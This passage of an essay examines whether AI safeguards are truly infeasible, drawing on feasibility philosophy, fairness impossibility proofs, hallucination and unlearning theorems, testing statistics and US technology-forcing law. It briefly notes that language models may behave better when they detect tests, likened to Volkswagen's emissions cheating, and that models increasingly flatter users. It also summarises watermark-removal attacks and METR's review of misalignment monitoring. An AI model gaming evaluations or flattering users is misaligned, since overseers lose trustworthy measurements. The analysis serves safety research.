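Political philosophers have studied feasibility closely because opponents of a reform often call it infeasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests. The first has a yes-or-no answer. As Silva (2019) explains in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, an outcome fails this test if a "hard" constraint, such as a contradiction or a law of nature, rules it out. The second is a matter of degree. An outcome is more feasible the more likely somebody's action would be to bring it about, given "soft" constraints such as money, institutions, culture and other people's motives.

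Lawford-Smith thinks the graded test is more useful in politics because it lets people compare options instead of ruling them out. It also suits most disputes about AI safeguards. Only contradictory demands and physical impossibilities permanently fail the yes-or-no test. A lack of money or staff only makes a safeguard less feasible, so a developer who calls it "infeasible" for that reason is treating a soft constraint as a hard one.

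Feasibility also changes over time. Lawford-Smith could not speak Portuguese, but she could enrol in a class and learn. Similarly, a developer who cannot build a safeguard today may be able to do the research that would make it possible. Under "ought implies can", the developer has no duty to build the safeguard now but may still have a duty to do the research.

The philosopher David Wiens objects to the split between hard and soft constraints. He points out that money, technology and motivation are all finite, and that people may be able to achieve each of two goals but not both together. Silva replies that he doesn't have to check whether he could cook all his favourite dishes on Sunday before finding out whether he can bake a chocolate cake that day. He would assess each goal separately and consider combinations later. Wiens's point still matters to a developer with a fixed number of engineers,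 who might be able to build any one of ten safeguards by the spring but not all ten. If each of the ten is a condition of release, the conditional duty requires the developer to wait.

The political philosopher David Estlund distinguishes being unable to do something from being unable to bring oneself to do it. In his example, Bill dumps his rubbish by the road and pleads that he is too selfish to do otherwise. Bill has no phobia or illness, and would succeed if he tried. Estlund thinks it would be silly to excuse him. *Reply to Wiens* (Estlund 2015) defends the general view that justice may require what people cannot bring themselves to do. Wiens holds that a lack of motivation can sometimes limit what justice demands. Southwood gives a harder case, in which a champion swimmer's phobia of jellyfish prevents him from even trying to save a drowning person.

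Companies don't have phobias, so a board that says it cannot delay a product because it does not want to lose the income is in Bill's position. An engineer at the same company may be in a different position, because the board's refusal really limits what she can achieve. It therefore matters who says "we cannot". The complaint that rivals would overtake a cautious company usually describes what the company is willing to lose.

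G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, went further and argued that our most basic moral principles do not depend on facts at all. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003) sets out his reasoning. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there must be a deeper principle that explains why it does, and that deeper principle would still hold if the fact were false. Suppose someone says that chatbots should not falsely accuse people of crimes because readers believe what chatbots say. That fact supports the rule only if it is wrong to ruin people's reputations with falsehoods, and this would still be wrong if nobody believed chatbots. According to *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, this chain of justification can end only in principles that no fact supports.

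If Cohen is right, a discovery about what engineers can build might change a rule about chatbots but could not refute the principle behind it. This gives the override view only limited support, because a basic principle can contain its own condition, such as "protect people's reputations where you can". Lawmakers also have to write rules, and sensible rules depend on many facts, including facts about engineering.

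### When the demands contradict each other

Some demands fail the yes-or-no test because no one could meet them together. The best-known case in AI concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected, using four quantities:

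- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates high-risk.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.

For any group and any method of prediction, simple counting gives

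FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of group A but a fifth of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk (80% of whom reoffend) | 500 | 200 |
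| People wrongly rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The equation gives the same false-positive rates, 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B. The developer could reduce group A's false-positive rate to 5% and keep the ratings equally reliable, but the tool would then miss 80% of group A's reoffenders.

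In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups would have a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The conflict is therefore large even when the base rates are fairly close.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same thing in both groups, reoffenders have the same average score in both, and so do non-reoffenders. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

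Neither result depends on using a computer, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that theirs applies equally to human decision-makers. Leaving the predictions to judges therefore does not satisfy the demand. A court could satisfy it by rating nobody high-risk, which would wrongly flag no one and miss every reoffender in both groups, but that means giving up prediction.

A court that keeps using predictions has to relax one of the demands, and there are good arguments for relaxing the demand for equal false-positive rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal rates do not measure fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false-positive rate falls when more people who will not reoffend enter the pool of defendants, even if the court detains as many harmless people as before. Making the rates equal can also hurt one group without helping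 the other. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with false-positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the second group raises its rate to 26.9%, so the tool wrongly flags nearly three times as many of that group's harmless members.

Yet ratings that are equally reliable on average can still send a harmless defendant to jail. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment. She also notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there a false positive does much less damage. A court should therefore probably give more weight to equal error rates when a rating can send someone to jail than when it leads to an offer of drug treatment.

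Both proofs take the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption, because people may behave differently depending on how a system classifies them. Reoffending figures also usually count arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. Better policing or social policy might narrow the gap in base rates between groups and so ease the conflict, but the developer of a risk tool cannot make those changes.

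## Which safeguards are beyond current AI techniques?

The conflict between measures of fairness follows from arithmetic, so no discovery will remove it. Most other claims that a safeguard is impossible have weaker support. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that people use "impossible" to mean either that somebody has proved a thing cannot be done, given certain axioms, or only that they can't see any way to do it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never used the word in the first sense.

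Developers can cite proofs about false statements, data removal and watermarks. But each proof rests on assumptions, and its conclusion may not apply to a developer who can avoid one of them.

### Never stating a falsehood

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a language model which predicts text well will state some falsehoods, even if its training text contains no errors. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Their proof covers facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text, just as it should rain on 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance.

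The argument uses an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then about a fifth of the facts in future text will be missing from the sample. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for facts outside the sample. But it can't distinguish those facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that look just like them, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

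Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts they proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

- s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data.
- E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for a birthday).
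- N is the number of training examples.
- δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

Suppose a calibrated model learns from 100 million examples, of which 20% state a birthday that appears only once. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18, so the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time.

The bound depends on δ being small. It usually is after pre-training, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training can make δ large, and the bound then no longer implies that the model will make errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for "base models", which have had no post-training. *Innovation*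 (2026) points out that the bound in the original theorem also becomes empty once the training set is large enough, without an extra assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) accordingly denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. The company compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions:

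| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one and lost only two points of accuracy, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) think this kind of scoring is a large part of why hallucination persists. They had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. All four then gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, which would discourage a developer competing on accuracy from using the method.

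Their remedy is to state the penalty for errors in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

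A system that declines every question never states a falsehood, but it is useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) describes the trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions, using established results about what no computer program can decide.

By late 2026 developers were making this trade-off between answering and abstaining in very different ways. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did so only 4% of the time. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model,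 had the next lowest rate, 8%, which supports OpenAI's remark that a small model can more easily identify questions it can't answer.

Stanford researchers found that the newest models hardly ever invent academic references, according to a Russian news report (Gubailovsky, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). Nearly half of the weaknesses they examined had gone, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, though the tendency to flatter users had grown. Kalai and Vempala had earlier seen no statistical reason for models to invent references, because most real ones appear in many places. Models are still not perfectly consistent, even on easy questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get such questions right every time, on which the best model scored 92.4%.

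A developer can't build a model that answers every question and is never wrong, because some people's birthdays, for example, aren't recorded anywhere. But that limit doesn't excuse a chatbot's inventing a birthday when it could have declined to answer.

### Removing one person's data

Someone who asks a company to erase their data may want its AI model not to have learned from the data at all, or only to stop repeating it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls these aims removal and suppression, and argues that people often expect a method designed for one to achieve the other.

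Researchers' "gold standard" for removing a person's records is to retrain the model without them. This is expensive, and it still does not control what the new model produces, because models generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him. Removing a person's records could even make the model less accurate about their birthday.

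Researchers have looked for ways to get the same result with less computation. One approach, SISA, divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires less retraining. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes SISA's overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

Other methods adjust the finished model. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, so that each step makes that text less probable. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proved that if two models are trained on the same two sets of data in opposite orders, applying the same unlearning steps to both moves their predictions apart. The distance between the models is measured as the average squared difference in their predictions. After enough steps, the minimum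 distance grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)² at each further step, where ρ depends partly on the step size and the forgotten data. If ρ is 0.1, fifty steps multiply the minimum by about 14,000. Two models that far apart cannot both match the same retrained model, so a method that ignores the order of training can't be relied on to match retraining for every model.

The proof covers linear regression with more parameters than data points, which is much simpler than a chatbot. Yu and colleagues therefore tested language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, training each on the same four datasets in four different orders. The models diverged in every case. After unlearning, the drop in their mathematics test scores varied by over 20% depending on the order, and they were slowest to forget what they had learned last.

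Yu and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to methods that also use the data to be kept, prepare for deletion during training, or rely on stronger access to the model or data. A company that trained its model without any plan for deletion therefore can't cite the theorem to show that planning would have been useless.

Recent methods each fail in some respect. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven by asking four questions:

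- Does the model forget the data?
- Does it keep its other knowledge?
- Can an outsider tell from its answers that somebody's data has gone?
- Can the company show the person evidence of the deletion?

No method did well on all four criteria. Several made the model forget the data and left good evidence of the deletion, but damaged the model's other knowledge. The researchers then added two steps, after which every method matched a retrained model on evidence and on hiding the deletion from outsiders, though the models still lost some other knowledge. In one of these steps, the original model drafts the answers, and any draft that would reveal the deleted data is rejected. Because the original weights stay in use, this looks more like suppression than removal, although it comes with better evidence of deletion than an ordinary filter.

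*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) notes that tests of whether a model has forgotten data measure changes in its behaviour, and so can't show that the data is unrecoverable. Formal guarantees of forgetting exist for smaller models but are weaker for models as large as language models.

OpenAI's statement to the Canadian regulators that unlearning is "not currently feasible" is therefore roughly right about removing data from a finished model reliably and with little computation. It would be wrong about removal by retraining, and it has little bearing on suppression, which the company already offers.

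### Watermarks that nobody can erase

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in a model's output so that a detector can later identify its source. A watermark is "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without noticeably spoiling the text or picture. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarking is impossible if, roughly, an attacker can make alterations that preserve the output's quality and can tell whether an altered version is still good. The researchers also removed the watermarks of three existing schemes for text, and of others for images, with only minor loss of quality.

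Unlike most claims of infeasibility, this one will probably get stronger as technology improves. Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models become more capable.

The theorem doesn't rule out weaker watermarks. A mark that a determined person can erase will still identify output from the many people who never try to erase it. A company can easily obey a rule to mark whatever its model produces, but it cannot obey a rule that every AI-generated picture must stay identifiable whatever anyone does to it. Under the override view, that stricter rule would keep all picture generators off the market, so a lawmaker should first decide what the mark is for. A weak watermark may be enough to tell ordinary readers where a picture came from, but it is poor protection against a skilled forger.

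### Why tests cannot establish very small risks

The strictest demand on a developer is to guarantee that a model will never show some forbidden behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Kalai and Vempala observe that language models commonly give every possible text some probability, however small. Such a model could in principle produce any forbidden text, so nobody can guarantee that it won't. A filter lowers the risk but also makes mistakes, so in practice the developer has to show that failures are rare enough.

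Testing can show this only down to a certain level. Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure turns up. Even one in a million may be too high, since a chatbot that answered a billion questions a day would fail a thousand times a day.

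The same rule applies to OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 blocked private or sensitive information 100% of the time. If the company had tested 500 requests, for example, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 0.6%. Confirming Stuart Russell's suggested limit on extinction risk, one chance in 100 million per year, would take about 300 million years of safe operation.

A computer can send a chatbot three million questions fairly quickly, but making those questions representative is much harder because people use chatbots so unpredictably. Three million versions of the same question provide far less evidence than three million separate trials. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. For an agent that works unsupervised for days, each trial might take days as well, and testers can't let the agent cause real catastrophes to measure how often it would.

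Companies therefore combine tests with other evidence. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic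 withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. An expert's best guess that a risk is low also falls far short of showing that it is below one in a million, let alone one in 100 million.

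### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including those no tester thought of, which is why Russell wants developers to use designs they can prove things about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that developers would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise definition of which outcomes are safe, and a program that produces a checkable proof that the AI system stays within that definition.

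People already verify simple systems. Yampolskiy accepts that an inspector could fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. Writing the proof used to be a serious obstacle for larger systems, but AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check.

Critics object more to the other two requirements. A proof that a system won't defame anyone needs a mathematical definition of defamation, which would have to cover insinuation, jokes and true statements that mislead. A proof about a model of the world is also only as reliable as the model. If the model leaves out the possibility that an engineer will do what a chatbot tells him, the system may be dangerous even if the proof has no errors.

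Proofs are more promising for narrow properties of the code around a language model. A developer could perhaps prove that an AI agent's software never opens a network connection without permission, whatever text the model produces. That would help enforce Russell's red line against self-replication, but it would do little to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

Yampolskiy is much more pessimistic. He considers the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and concludes that nobody can make it completely safe. He thinks anything less than complete safety is inadequate when extinction is possible. He also complains that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable, even in principle.

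Although he talks of proofs, his overall conclusion is less firmly established than the theorems about calibration or watermarks. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", which is too loose to allow a proof either way. Yudkowsky's warning also applies, because a claim that something is impossible rules out every approach anyone will ever think of, and one success would refute it. Under Russell's burden of proof, though, it would be enough that no developer has shown how to keep control.

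### A claim that researchers put to the test

When a company says something is impossible but only means that it can't see how to do it, others can try. OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee, in evidence that newspapers reported in January 2024, that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed, meaning that its owners let anyone reuse it. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of text not limited to such sources.

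This shows that a useful language model doesn't require unlicensed text, but OpenAI had made a narrower claim about leading models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the Llama 2 model of this size scored about 45%, whereas OpenAI had reported about 86% for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers have since excluded some unlicensed text from the training data of larger models. Swiss public institutions released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training but did not limit it to openly licensed text, so it isn't a counterexample to OpenAI's claim either.

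OpenAI's wording also made the demand sound harder to meet than it was. Much openly licensed text is still under copyright, but developers may use it because the owner has given permission. Critics mostly wanted companies to get permission, which OpenAI could have sought from publishers. Kandpal and colleagues had a much smaller budget than OpenAI, so their experiment doesn't show how good a model a rich company could train on text it had permission to use. But it moves the dispute from whether such training is possible to how much performance a company would lose and what licences would cost.

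### Products that cannot do what they advertise

In all these cases the product works but the safeguard is missing. Sometimes the product itself cannot work. In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) uses "Impossible AI" for systems said to perform a task that no AI could ever perform. His examples include software said to detect criminality or sexual orientation from a face. The Israeli company Faception, for instance, has claimed it can tell from a picture of a person's face whether they are a terrorist.

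The tasks are impossible for different reasons. Critics of such software argue that criminality isn't a human trait, so there is nothing to detect. Sexual orientation is a real trait, but they deny that anyone can read it from facial features. Emotion recognition typically relies on the theory that each emotion has a uniform outward expression, but Sharma reports that modern research has repeatedly rejected this theory.

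A diagnostic model that can't explain its results may still detect cancers, but a lie detector that can't detect lies has no benefits to weigh against its faults. Adding safeguards can even make matters worse, because a rule that an emotion detector must be equally accurate for all races implies that it works for at least some people. Sharma therefore wants critics to ask whether a system works before they ask whether it is fair, and warns them against exaggerating its abilities to condemn it.

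It is often hard to say which products belong in this group. Sharma takes his examples from earlier literature and doesn't defend them in detail. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, recommended banning emotion recognition in federal law enforcement but not everywhere, because it thought some uses might prove valuable. Predictive policing is an even more doubtful example. Burglaries cluster on certain streets, so a program that forecasts their locations may do better than chance. A city could reject such a program for good reasons, such as poor accuracy or unfair treatment of residents, without showing that the task is impossible.

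## Do strict requirements produce missing technology?

The researchers who trained language models on openly licensed text tested OpenAI's claim of impossibility on a small budget. A government can test such claims on a much larger scale by passing a law that existing technology cannot satisfy and leaving the industry to develop what is missing, an approach lawyers call technology-forcing. Stuart Russell and his co-authors want red lines for AI to work partly this way. If technology-forcing works, some safeguards are missing only because no law has required them. American environmental and workplace law has used technology-forcing since the 1970s, with mixed results.

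### The 90% cut in car emissions

Before 1970, federal limits on car exhaust had to match what was already feasible, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a settlement. Congress changed its approach with the 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the new limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile.

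Congress also let carmakers apply for one extra year. The EPA could grant it only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had made every good-faith effort and shown that the technology was not available, and a National Academy of Sciences study had not indicated otherwise.

Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972, and the EPA refused them all. Manufacturers and their suppliers had tested 500 cars by then. Only one had met the limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The EPA therefore predicted the result with a formula:

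emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

Suppose a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. The EPA's factor for Ford cars, 0.80, gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, so the car would pass. The academy's factor of 2.5 gives 0.75 grams, so it would fail. The agency had no suitable test car for General Motors, so it took the exhaust of a car without a converter and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would work equally well.

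The carmakers challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the judges rejected the industry's broadest objection, that technology counted as available only if it already existed when a company applied. They reasoned that engineers could keep improving it during the two years before production. But they also held that the EPA had to show its predictions were reliable, and the agency had not explained, for instance, why a Ford's emissions would fall as the car aged. They sent the case back to the EPA.

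The judges reached this decision by comparing two possible mistakes. If the EPA granted a delay that turned out to be unnecessary, the air would be slightly dirtier for a while, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% fewer hydrocarbons than uncontrolled ones. If it refused a delay that turned out to be necessary, the government would have to stop car production, on which about one in seven American jobs depended. The judges were sure it would never do so, and expected it to relax the limits at the last moment instead. That would hurt Ford, the company that was ahead, because its cars would be cleaner but drive worse than its rivals' cars.

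The EPA granted the extra year in April 1973 but set interim limits, which were stricter in California. Most 1975-model American cars then had catalytic converters, devices in the exhaust pipe that turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. Lead in petrol ruins these converters, so the EPA had also ordered the oil industry to make nearly lead-free petrol widely available by July 1974. The law thus got the technology into cars on time, but Congress later postponed the full 90% cut by five years for hydrocarbons, to 1980, and by six years for carbon monoxide, to 1981.

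### Infeasibility as a legal defence

The same Act required each state to plan how it would meet national standards for clean air. Union Electric, a power company in Missouri, argued that it could not comply with its state's limits on sulphur dioxide, and asked the courts to overturn the EPA's approval of the plan. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused in *Union Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1976). Congress had listed the grounds on which the EPA could reject a state's plan, and the Court found infeasibility "wholly foreign" to them. It held that the agency had to approve a plan that would meet the health standards within three years "even if attainment does not appear possible".

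The ruling was narrower than this wording suggests, because it concerned only the approval of plans, and the company could still ask Missouri for an exemption. But a company without an exemption had to find the technology or close. The duty had the same conditional form as "do not deploy unless the system has the safeguard", and judges applied it without difficulty. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but doubted that Congress would have wanted it if legislators had foreseen a city losing its electricity. Congress loosened the Act the following year, and *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments* considers whether this was a "tactical retreat" from technology-forcing.

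### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from the gas vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a liver cancer so rare that at most 30 Americans a year developed it. The workplace limit for vinyl chloride was then 500 parts per million (ppm). In March, the chemical manufacturers' trade association called anything below 50 ppm "all but impossible to meet", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaigning website that collects such warnings. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, lowered the limit to 50 ppm in April and to 1 ppm in October.

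OSHA's own consultant got most of its information by visiting the companies, and it agreed with them. It thought PVC plants could not reliably get average vinyl chloride levels below 10 to 15 ppm. It predicted that the price of vinyl chloride would rise from 7.41 to 12.71 cents a pound if OSHA required the lowest level that instruments could detect.

The manufacturers sued and lost. The Second Circuit held in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975) that OSHA could set standards that required new technology. The judges noted that Goodrich had already cut average levels at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months, and told the companies to have "more faith in their own technological potentialities". Workers had to wear respirators wherever engineering fell short, so the rule did not depend wholly on new technology.

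The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, reviewed the outcome in 1995. The main industries had complied fully within 18 months. The consultant had predicted a cost of about $1 billion, but the companies spent $228 million to $278 million. They mostly used methods that everyone had foreseen, such as sealing leaks and improving ventilation. A new process for stripping leftover gas out of the plastic also helped, and it reached the market within a year of the rule.

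### California's electric cars

Unlike the vinyl chloride industry, the carmakers who opposed California's electric car quota were largely right about what they could do. In 1990 the California Air Resources Board ordered large manufacturers to make 2% of the cars they produced for the state emission-free from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. Battery cars were the only practical way to comply. Ordinary lead-acid batteries were too weak, and the Los Angeles Times' *State Takes Sharp Turn on Emissions* reported that better ones still cost too much. Carmakers had another reason for caution. Batteries wear out sooner than electric motors, and *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle* (2020) points out that this favours battery makers.

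The board weakened the requirement in stages. According to its *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), in 1996 it dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and in 1998 it began to give partial credit for extremely clean cars that still burned petrol. Large manufacturers still had to make 4% of their fleets fully emission-free, but in 2001 the board halved that to 2%, as WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reported. By the start of 2003 the rule might have required as few as 4,650 such cars, down from the roughly 100,000 regulators had envisaged in 1990.

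The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) concluded that the programme had done little to make batteries cheaper or better. The programme did help put thousands of very clean petrol and hybrid cars on the road, which improved the air. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) adds that the quota may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, a pioneering electric car. Electric cars became common only after lithium-ion batteries, which electronics companies had first sold for portable devices, got much cheaper. The missing technology therefore arrived after the deadline, and mostly for reasons other than the quota.

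### How accurate are forecasts of cost?

Campaigners often cite the vinyl chloride case because the forecast was so wrong, so it is a poor guide to how accurate forecasts usually are. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares regulators' predictions for 28 rules with later studies of the same rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

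Total costs that come in under the forecast are weak evidence that regulation is usually a bargain, because often the rule had removed less pollution than planned and the public paid less for a smaller benefit. Predictions of the cost per unit of pollution were much more accurate, and those by the EPA and OSHA were too high about as often as they were too low.

In 1978, OSHA cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre. It gave the smelters that recycle old batteries five years to comply and expected them to adopt new smelting technology. By early 1994 they had invested at most $20 million, whereas OSHA had predicted about $150 million in the same dollars. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that most of the plants still exceeded even the old limit, so the low spending was not evidence that the rule had succeeded cheaply. The only American smelter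 to use one of the new processes had gone bankrupt, and OSHA had not enforced the rule very firmly. The lead in workers' blood did fall appreciably, but this was partly because companies gave them respirators and places to wash.

An earlier version of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives several reasons why cost forecasts run high. Regulators rarely allow for inventions, and they sometimes deliberately estimate the highest likely cost in case a company sues. Companies also complain when an official estimate is too low but have no reason to correct one that is too high. Costs were lower than predicted for nearly all the rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let companies find their own cheapest method. For example, early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits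 later traded at about $150.

Harrington and his colleagues left companies' forecasts out of their count because companies may exaggerate on purpose. But they describe a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, in which the EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and the industries' overestimates were somewhat larger. They also warn that a rule may turn out to be cheap because of an invention it did not cause. And when companies win a delay by predicting that a rule will ruin them, the extra time can itself lower costs. It would therefore be reasonable to discount an AI company's estimate of a safeguard's cost, but not to assume that the true cost is a quarter of the estimate.

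### What would forcing need in AI?

Strict requirements seem to work best when the law sets a target that inspectors can measure, engineers have a plausible way to reach it, and companies believe they will be penalized for missing it. It also helps if the law allows limited delays. These conditions are drawn from only a few cases, so they are closer to rules of thumb than to tested findings.

Numerical requirements are easy to write into law, but the rules that failed had them too. For chatbots, a regulator could measure how often a model makes false statements about a sample of real people. But a company can pass a test without meeting its purpose. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cleaned the exhaust only when it detected an emissions test. Language models might detect tests and behave better only during them, without any engineer intending it, so inspectors would also need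 to sample ordinary use. No comparable measurement exists for a one-in-100-million chance of extinction, so a law could only force developers to pass narrower safety tests.

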